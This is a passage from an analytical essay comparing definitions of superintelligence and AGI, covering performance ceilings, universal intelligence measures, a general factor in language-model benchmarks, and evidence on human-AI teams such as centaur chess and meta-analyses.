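A threshold that demands a large lead may also be impossible to meet. Suppose the median doctor gets 80 percent of diagnoses right and the best doctor gets 95. If an ASI must beat the best doctor by twice that gap, it would need to get 125 percent right. The target becomes possible if the gap is measured as a ratio of error rates. The best doctor makes a quarter as many errors as the median doctor, 5 percent against 20, so twice that gap means the ASI can make at most a sixteenth as many errors as the best doctor, or about 0.3 percent. But if 2 percent of cases are impossible to diagnose from the available information, no AI will reach that rate. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that human performance is already close to this kind of limit in some important areas, such as forecasting elections.

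Kokotajlo's definition is compatible with nearly all of this. The AI only has to beat 95 percent, and with 2 percent of cases impossible it can still score up to 98. The definition fails only where the best humans are already perfect. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can be better at it than they are. If such a game were on the list, superintelligence would be impossible for a trivial reason. Replacing "better at every task" with dominance fixes this, since an AI can then tie on some tasks.

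A critic who uses ceilings to argue that superintelligence is impossible has to show more than that ceilings exist. Under Kokotajlo's wording, the critic needs an important task on which the best humans already perform as well as possible. Such a task isn't enough if superintelligence is defined by dominance, because the critic then needs a task on which AI can't match the best humans.

Kokotajlo also argued that the spread among a field's top performers suggests how close they are to the limit of performance. If a few are far ahead of everyone else, it would be an odd coincidence for the limit to lie just above the current leader, but if the top performers are bunched together, they may be approaching it. He thought scientific research was a clear case of a wide spread, with the very best researchers orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, while the best plumber might be only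 twice as fast as an ordinary one. This is reasonable up to a point, but some of the productivity gap among researchers comes from luck, funding and good students, so the gap overstates how much their abilities differ.

Narayanan raised a good objection to the definition when he asked where the dramatic acceleration would come from if AI is only a little better than people, since nobody would expect the economy to grow tenfold because humans got slightly better at something. He also noted that Kokotajlo allowed for low ceilings when defining superintelligence but relied on a long tail of extraordinary performance when predicting its effects. Kokotajlo replied that this varies from field to field, and that being slightly better was only the minimum, with AI likely to be much better at many things. Both points are fair, but they mean that the definition alone guarantees very little. The forecasters'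 case that slight superiority would be enough depends on the speed and number of AI systems, which the definition doesn't mention.

### Who chooses the relevant tasks

When Kokotajlo explained his definition, he invited Narayanan to list all the domains he thought were important. Whether an AI meets such a definition can depend on what is on the list. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would take before AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AGI by this measure had already arrived, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay worth $1 billion forever. Few AI researchers accept this definition of AGI.

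Most lists of tasks are either economic or strategic. The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even this wording is open to dispute. When the writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met it, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and called for clearer milestones. The definition also depends heavily on its date. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work in the early 1900s, so the definition would then have fit the internal combustion engine. An engine isn't highly autonomous, but the point about the date holds. The usual lists have since dropped physical work altogether.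 According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, this happened once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

A strategic list includes the tasks that would give whoever did them best an advantage over everyone else, such as AI research, hacking, planning and weapons design. The AI evaluation organisation METR quotes a 1997 definition of AGI, written in the context of international security, that covers any phase of "industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. The forecasters also care most about strategic tasks. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says that most of its case for AI's importance rests on adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries.

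Yet its test for TED-AI and ASI is economic. The people who do advanced AI research, break into computer networks or design weapons are a tiny share of American remote workers. An AI could automate 95 percent of remote jobs without being able to do any of these, while an AI that surpassed everyone at AI research and hacking could fail the test because it was bad at bookkeeping and customer service. The forecasters would surely be more alarmed by the second AI. They might reply that these abilities will arrive together in practice. They do estimate general ability from ability at AI research in their model, but they describe that step as very rough.

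Readers have noticed gaps in these definitions. One asked under the *Q1 2026 timelines update* whether TED-AI includes visual and spatial tasks, such as designing a machine with hundreds of moving parts that works when built. Another asked about the Automated Coder milestone, which the forecasters define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The reader wondered how anyone would know, since no company has to make that choice. Such a preference is hard to observe, although someone could ask the company's staff about it.

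A list as open as "every relevant task" can also be criticized as circular. If the relevant tasks are those at which superhuman ability would change the world, then superintelligence would change the world by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from saying so. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that an ASI, as AI 2027 defines it, would have to be a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. Near the end of the debate, Kokotajlo said he expected AI companies to win over the government, possibly with help from their AIs, because superintelligent AIs would be better at lobbying than the best lobbyists. If lobbying is one of the relevant tasks, that is true by definition, but it gives no reason to think that an AI built to excel at research will also be good at lobbying.

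The charge has less force against a list of tasks fixed beforehand. Observers can check whether an AI outperforms the best people at forty named tasks without waiting to see what happens to the world. The claim that such an AI would transform the economy is separate and needs its own argument. The 95 percent test is much closer to a fixed list than "every relevant task" is. It is a mistake to use a short list to argue that superintelligence is near and then a long list to describe what it will be able to do.

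### Tasks that change as AI improves

Fixing the list of tasks raises a different objection. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" because when AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and therefore less valuable, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. An AI that outperforms people at most valuable work this year might not do so a few years later, even if it hasn't gotten any worse.

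In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of overseeing AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers now monitor and program machines. They borrow an example from the sociologist Karen Levy, of truck drivers who also inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, make repairs, talk to customers and deal with paperwork. An AI that drove perfectly on the motorway would leave most of these other tasks to people.

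The forecasters give a partial answer in their footnotes, where they test the AI on jobs as they exist today. An AI that passes this test will still have passed after the economy changes. But the result no longer shows how much work people would have left when the AI arrived, which many readers want to learn from an economic definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that outperforming people at valuable work is a property of the state of the world, not of an AI system. They consider it a category error to test for it in a laboratory. For example, medical researchers have to run experiments on people, and society shouldn't and won't let AI systems do this on a large scale by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI can't do the job, however capable it is. They made the same point when they called strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment.

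The critics are right that doing a job takes permission as well as ability, but abilities can still be compared. A human researcher without permission to run trials can't do the job either. If the AI and the human have the same permissions, equipment and time, any remaining difference in performance comes from ability. The forecasters try to hold these conditions fixed by specifying a large company's resources and three months of preparation. They specify the AI's conditions more fully than the human's, but they could specify the human's too.

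The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simulate a hospital or a law firm realistically enough to test an AI in it. If they are right, nobody will know whether an AI can do the work until organisations have adopted it widely. Benchmarks are easier to run, but developers can train for them without making the AI useful. So if Kokotajlo's definition uses tasks simple enough to score, a high score may not mean much, and if it uses real jobs, people may not learn whether an AI meets the definition until years after it is built.

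The forecasters' best answer to the objection that the tasks people do keep changing is that a sufficiently capable AI would learn the new tasks too. People keep their jobs when technology takes over a task because they can learn another one. In their joint article, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues agree that strong AGI would be better at this than people are. By definition, it would learn, adapt and generalize at least as well as the best humans, and it would be faster and cheaper, so it could take up new work first. This is a real concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, because their account of people moving on to new tasks applies to AI that learns less well than people do, which strong AGI by definition does not.

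But this conclusion follows from the definition, so it can't show that anyone will build such a system. The forecasters still expect automated AI research to produce one. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think an AI able to learn any job would need long experience of real jobs, and that hospitals, firms and the public would limit how fast it could gain that experience.

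## Whether intelligence can be put on a single scale

The forecasters' definitions compare AI with people task by task, so they don't need an overall scale of intelligence. But the AI Futures Project hints at one in a footnote, which suggests that abilities are correlated in language models, as they are in people. If this is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to one-dimensional scales is weaker than it seems. Theorists have tried to define a single scale that could score any possible agent, and statisticians have tested whether a single underlying ability could explain the test results of real AI systems.

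### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

The agent, *π*, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, *μ*, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Chess and guessing coin tosses for money are both environments. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.

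*K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the "reference machine". Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is a weighted sum like those used to compare an AI with the best humans, but it covers an infinite list of tasks and uses a rule to set the weights. The rule comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want agents that bet on simple patterns to score well.

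The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever has paid off before scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is an imaginary agent that considers every environment consistent with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They thought people might not do especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

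Narayanan and Kapoor overstated their case when they wrote that intelligence is not well defined, especially when comparing species. There is an exact definition that covers every species, whether or not anyone should accept its rankings.

### The arbitrary part

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. They reply that a definition of intelligence doesn't have to provide a way to measure it. Mathematicians define random sequences in a similar way, although no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random.

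The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, since a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose that only two environments matter. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, and agent B does the reverse. If the first takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, A scores four times as much as B. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too. Any reference machine can simulate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, which limits how much description lengths can differ between machines, but a difference of a few bits can be enough to reverse a ranking.

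Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of machine can make a large difference in the worst case. For any agent that a computer could run, they construct a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the first departure from that agent's behaviour brings zero reward from then on. On this machine the agent scores close to the maximum, even if it does nothing. AIXI can score close to the minimum on a machine chosen to work against it. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural ones.

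Another of their theorems affects definitions based on dominance. If the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's action and punishes the second's. On such a list, even Mozart does not dominate a tree shrew. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only after someone has left out most of the possible tasks, so the forecasters' choice of relevant tasks matters even more.

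Critics have also attacked the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all of an agent's score comes from environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, even though almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the measure's wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

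In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's terms, intelligence is vague, because several reference machines seem acceptable and their rankings can conflict. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure an AI's intelligence with a single number, but it doesn't make the concept incoherent.

### Intelligence as a continuum

Legg and Hutter returned to the measure in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote. They and their colleagues use the score to justify treating intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at its far end. They place AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and ASI far beyond it, ahead of even large organisations of experts. Because the score can rise gradually, they see no need to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins.

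Forecasters say they do not mean the intelligence score literally. They also accept that a real system's abilities may remain uneven, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

This is a reasonable answer to a critic who demands a sharp threshold, because a concept can be clear without one, just as midnight is clearly night even though dusk is gradual. It is weaker evidence that AI will advance along a single line. Any set of weights, even a poorly chosen one, gives a continuous score, and changing the weights can change which of two systems ranks higher. The other part of the definition, which requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest, determines whether a system is an ASI. It defines ASI by performance, much as the forecasters do.

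### A version that can be measured

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to turn the theory into a working test. The questions are sequences to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, which are the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. He uses a language model as the reference machine, since it already contains a great deal of human knowledge, and defines the difficulty of a question as

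the cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(number of tokens generated).

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the model's reasoning and answers. The hint must lead the reference model to the right continuation, and it takes more bits if the model assigns its wording a lower probability. In practice, the program searches for good hints without trying them all, so it finds an upper limit on the difficulty. A test-taker's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right.

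Hernández-Orallo's program produced 151 sequences, and he certified 51 of them with his main reference model, Qwen3-14B. He gave these to twelve language models, which did worse as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). Some questions were hard enough that much stronger models could still score higher.

The choice of reference machine still matters. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 stays above two-thirds accuracy up to 69 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to only 59. With Phi-4, the figures are 59 for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite. Phi-4 certified a smaller set of questions, so this reversal may be partly chance, but Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that such reversals are possible. The two weakest models come last with either reference machine, so only the close comparisons are unstable, as with Mozart, Einstein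 and the tree shrew.

The test covers only one kind of puzzle, in English and with a Western slant, and all twelve test-takers were language models. The forecasters can use it as a scale for comparing AI systems at one kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show how far any of those systems is from a human.

### What a common factor is

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The correlations could have been negative, since people who spent more time on Latin might have spent less on arithmetic.

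Factor analysis is a search for a few hidden quantities that could account for correlations like these. Psychologists call the factor common to all the tests *g*, for general intelligence. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If five tests were uncorrelated, the best total would capture 20 percent of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, it would capture (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5, or 52 percent. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single component typically captures 40 to 60 percent in people.

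The statistic *g* doesn't show that the brain contains one general ability. Krakauer describes several rival explanations. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests, or different abilities may help each other develop. On these accounts, *g* is like a price index, which summarises prices without causing them. The forecasters could accept this, because a good summary is enough to predict how someone will do on a test they haven't taken.

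### The evidence from language models

The early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three: comprehension, reasoning, and skill at predicting the next piece of text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor common to every test and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. The general factor was stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac thought similarity between the tests might have inflated it, and noted that machines, unlike people, don't tire during a long exam.

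Later work mostly supports a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one, as does Krakauer's analysis of models released up to 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from the HELM benchmark | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66 percent of the variation |
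| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90 percent |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a single component captures a larger share when there are fewer tests or the tests are more alike. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the disagreement about the number of factors to changes in the AI systems that researchers could study.

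A single factor can also leave some structure unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds that one factor fits the whole leaderboard, but that models scoring above its predictions on a test of common sense tend to score below them on a test of resisting popular falsehoods.

The best-known practical use of the common factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks into one score, so that people can compare models released years apart even if no single test suits both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same numerical scale, using the numbers that best reproduce the known results. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks. If the same models do well on benchmark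 A and badly on B, B must be harder, and a model tested only on B can be compared with one tested only on A.

This works because models rank in much the same order on most tests. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, nearly as high between different categories of benchmark (0.68) as within them (0.79). One dimension reproduced the scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second dimension, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Hernández-Orallo's puzzle scores also correlate fairly well with the index (0.76 for the ten models that appear in both).

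The forecasters' footnote was right about language models, and the pattern is, if anything, stronger in them than in people. The claim that one model is generally more capable than another usually has a clear meaning and supports decent guesses about how they would compare on tests neither has taken.

### How much of it is growth

Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. A common factor among AI models could arise in the same way, since developers train later models with more computing power and data, and these models do better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for this reason.

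Krakauer tested whether progress over time produces the single factor by subtracting the trend over time from each model's scores, leaving only how far the model was ahead of or behind others from the same date. The share of variance captured by one component fell from 90 to 77 percent, so progress over time inflates the factor but doesn't create it.

Removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of scale, because companies release large and small models in the same month. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying dimensions were enough to describe the performance of about 100 public models. They also found that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned training compute into capabilities. The common factor may therefore largely reflect how much effective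 training a model has had.

Narayanan and Kapoor can say that the factor describes how developers make models and is not evidence of a general intelligence inside them. The forecasters can answer that this makes little difference to their predictions. If more computing power improves all abilities together, a company that keeps adding it should expect broad gains, whatever the cause.

However, the gains may be getting less uniform. Krakauer found that one component captured 92 percent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 percent among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies trying different designs and specialising. His sample of fourteen models is small, and his tests never confirmed a second factor.

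Krakauer also subtracted the common component and found that most of the leftover scores were negatively correlated, which he reads as trade-offs between skills. Much of this negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, and a model above zero on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of around −0.25, and his average is −0.24. The groupings are more interesting, with competition mathematics staying close to advanced science, and school arithmetic close to coding.

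### Why people don't fit on the same scale

A common factor describes how models differ from each other, so it leaves out whatever they have in common, including their shared weaknesses. For example, if three hypothetical models scored 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 6 and 7 in long-term memory, a single factor would account for all the variation, because the two sets of scores rise in perfect step. Yet all three would have jagged profiles, and even the best would have a very poor memory. A person who scored 60 in mathematics and 90 in memory would be ahead of the weakest model on both and behind the strongest in mathematics, but would not fit anywhere on the line through the models' scores.

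The same problem affects an index like Epoch AI's if someone adds human scores to it. The method requires each benchmark to have a single difficulty, but a benchmark can be easy for people and hard for models. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. They were writing mainly about comparisons between species, and we can learn little about how a language model compares with a human from a scale that works well among language models.

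Even among models, the ranking on the index means more than the size of the gaps. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. The index could therefore rise steadily while growth in real ability speeds up or slows down, and anyone who defines superintelligence by the size of the lead, as the AI Futures Project does with ASI, can't use such an index to measure that lead.

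The common factor helps the forecasters most in their mathematical model, where they estimate an AI's general ability from its ability at AI research. If abilities rise together, a large advance in one suggests advances in the others. But the correlations come from AIs that companies were trying to improve in many ways at once. A company that trained an AI mainly to do AI research could weaken the link that makes this estimate reasonable.

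## Comparing AI with people who use AI

The definitions and scores described so far mostly compare AI with people working without it. On Bankless, Narayanan said that a "technologically unaided biological human" was the wrong thing to compare AI with. He would compare AI with people who use the same AI, and he expects it to do no better than they do.

### The argument from tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument builds on a remark in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. If tools make the difference, a fair measure of human ability has to include them, and AI is one more tool. Narayanan said on Bankless that if people stay in control and use AI as a tool, gains in its capability are effectively gains in human intelligence.

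Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it. Where a real task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. The comparison matters to them because, they argue, AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

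One version of the claim is true but has little content. Anyone who has an AI can hand in its answer unchanged, so a person who knows when to do that never has to do worse than the AI alone, however capable it becomes. Narayanan predicted on Bankless that AI would be "equal to humans operating with the help of AI", but a person who merely copies the AI's answers also equals the AI. His prediction could therefore come true whether people are indispensable or add nothing.

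### What a person adds

The forecasters' published answer is short. In one of its jokes about size, the AI Futures Project asks whether a human standing on top of a train is in some sense larger than either the train or the human alone. More seriously, the forecasters expect many unsettled questions about how AIs compare with "AI-human combinations" when the gap is small. They think these questions will fade once AI is far enough ahead, but they don't explain how.

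Kokotajlo tried another approach on Bankless, asking Narayanan to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything. Such aliens would plainly be competitors, however people used them. Narayanan replied that treating AI systems as an alien colony would be a choice that people don't have to make. This reply concerns who should have authority over AI and leaves open how much people would add to its work.

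A stronger reply can start from that question, although the forecasters don't put it this way. It would measure the human contribution as the team's performance minus the performance of the AI alone. An axe can't fell a tree by itself, so with older tools the human contribution is nearly everything the team achieves. This is why it seems natural to credit people with what their tools can do. The history of tools is a poor guide to an AI that, unlike an axe, can do the whole job unaided.

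Here is an invented example. An AI judges 100 insurance claims and gets 90 right. A claims handler then checks them all, correcting 60 percent of the AI's errors but also wrongly changing 2 percent of its right answers. She fixes 6 claims and spoils about 2, so the team gets about 94 right and her contribution is 4. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, the contribution is

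*c*(1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*.

This is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is about 97 percent for this handler. Suppose the firm buys a better AI that gets 98 claims right. She now corrects about 1 of its mistakes and spoils about 2 of its correct decisions, so the team gets 97 right. Her skill hasn't changed, but the firm would make fewer mistakes without her checks.

Her contribution also has to be worth what she costs. Suppose the AI takes a minute and costs a dollar per claim, and she adds 20 minutes and $20. With the original AI, the firm pays her $2,000 for 4 more right answers, or $500 each. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the firm $5,000, but not if it costs $100. The delay may matter more than the money, since the AI alone finishes in under two hours and the team needs 35 hours.

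Once the person adds nothing to the team's performance or makes it worse, the team is the same AI with an added expense rather than a separate competitor. The person then has no reason to be reassured that AI can't beat the team by much.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer, which is that the handler doesn't have to check everything. If the AI flagged its 10 least certain claims, and she corrected 3 errors among them without introducing new ones, each correction would cost only about $67. The essay argues against having a person approve every decision, because the person tends to approve them without scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. It recommends audits and monitoring instead. How much people add therefore depends on both how good the AI is and how they divide the work with it.

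### Human–computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and AI. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a chess program. They drew 3–3. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs and mixed teams known as centaurs. An amateur team skilled with chess software won the first, surprising those who had expected a grandmaster to win. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although programs were already better than any human.

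It is less clear whether freestyle teams played better moves. For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 freestyle performances with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, 85 were freestyle. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, freestyle did slightly worse than the programs. The programs that did best on errors had played under longer time limits than the freestyle teams, which may explain some of this.

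Centaurs were still winning in 2014, when a team called Intagrand came first among 30 entrants with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *intagrand wins the freestyle battle 2014*. In a 2017 tournament, a program finished first and the best centaur third. Some players still thought the human was useful. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, from 2018, says the centaur is the strongest chess player on the planet. But the centaur it describes also has a dedicated computer, stored solutions to endgames and an opening repertoire deepened over years, and a program could use most of these without a person.

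*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that a program playing without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz games. This shows how far programs are ahead of unaided people, at least at fast chess, but it doesn't show what a person would add to a program. Even a much weaker player would be valuable if they knew exactly when the program was about to go wrong.

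Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how hard that is to know. They simulated a team of two programs: Maia, which imitates strong human amateurs, and Leela, which learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they averaged 0.40 and 0.35 alone. With an expert chess program as manager, the team scored up to 0.50. A manager trained only to recognise which partner to trust, without being shown their proposed moves, reached 0.54. Shoresh and Loewenstein also built an "oracle" manager that could simulate the opponent's responses, and it reached 0.80. So choosing well between the partners' moves could improve the team's play far more than any realistic manager did.

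Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger and left Maia as it was. At the smallest gap in strength they tested, the realistic managers still improved on Leela alone. At larger gaps, only the oracle did. It chose Maia only rarely, on a few moves that mattered a lot. Maia could still contribute, but the realistic managers couldn't identify the moves where it would help.

Chess therefore partly supports each side. If Intagrand's win is representative, people could still improve on the best programs' play for about seventeen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Their contribution then seems to have faded as the programs improved, even though the people got no worse. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this because they already treat chess as a special case.

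### Experiments on other tasks

To measure the human contribution, an experiment has to test the AI alone as well as the human-AI team. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations so they could pool results from different tasks.

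On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, so adding people made the results worse.

Two tasks from a single study show how this can happen. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both.

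| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. On this account, the bird-watchers corrected many of the AI's errors and changed few of its right answers to wrong ones.

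*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used systems that sort things into categories, and that they predate today's language models. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), did a newer analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and screen the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and started partly from reviews of AI in clinical medicine, software engineering, education and creative work.

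The pattern is much the same. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. If results follow a bell curve, the average team would score at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's solo results. The person was the better partner in some experiments, so this figure doesn't exactly measure the human contribution. The results also vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular profession.

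Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include a score for the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps a doctor or programmer, but not whether that person improves on what the AI does without help. People's impressions are not a reliable substitute for these scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes productivity research in which participants, forecasters and experts in the field all predicted that AI would greatly speed up the work, but it slowed the work down.

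Taken literally, the essay's claim fails on many of the tasks in these experiments, because the AI got more answers right than people using it did, and that is a useful sense in which it was better. But the participants may poorly represent the AI users Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after the AI had made its suggestion, and only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams that divided the work did better. People recruited from online task sites gained less from AI than other participants did.

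Most participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamines the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and finds that in most of the research, people were never told whether their answers were right. Teams tended to do better in studies that gave this feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the team on average outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than the feedback might be responsible. Still, a radiologist who has used the same system for a year presumably knows its weaknesses better than someone who started using it that morning.

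Improvements in AI work against this. If people are bad at judging when to overrule a better partner, each new model makes the problem worse on any task that stays the same. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it will be older than the ones people use now. The experiments leave out another group of tasks that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, those that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. The 2024 analysis couldn't include these because it needed a score for each partner.

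### What performance scores miss

Even the "AI alone" in these experiments had human help, because a researcher chose the question, worded it and decided what counted as a right answer. In ordinary work, such tasks can be much of the job. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into specifying what they want. On Bankless, Narayanan imagined software engineers who spend their time talking to a client while AI writes a program just for that client.

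This is a gap in the evidence, but it includes both finding out what a client needs and having the need in the first place. An AI might become better than any engineer at finding out what a client needs, as Kokotajlo's definition requires. Having the need, however, is not a skill. A client who wants a quiet restaurant isn't outperforming the AI that finds one, and however much AI improves, the success of the search will still depend on what the client wanted.

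Legal responsibility may also keep people in work. Narayanan described on Bankless how Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its customer-service chatbot gave them wrong information. Someone had to be responsible for the mistake, whether or not any employee could have given better answers than the chatbot. A firm may therefore keep a person in charge even when that person adds nothing to accuracy, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the AI is no more capable than the person.

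### Organisations as the standard

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues instead use a large organisation of experts as the standard. They take its performance to be the best it could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or many people working together. A system that only matched human experts across the board would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

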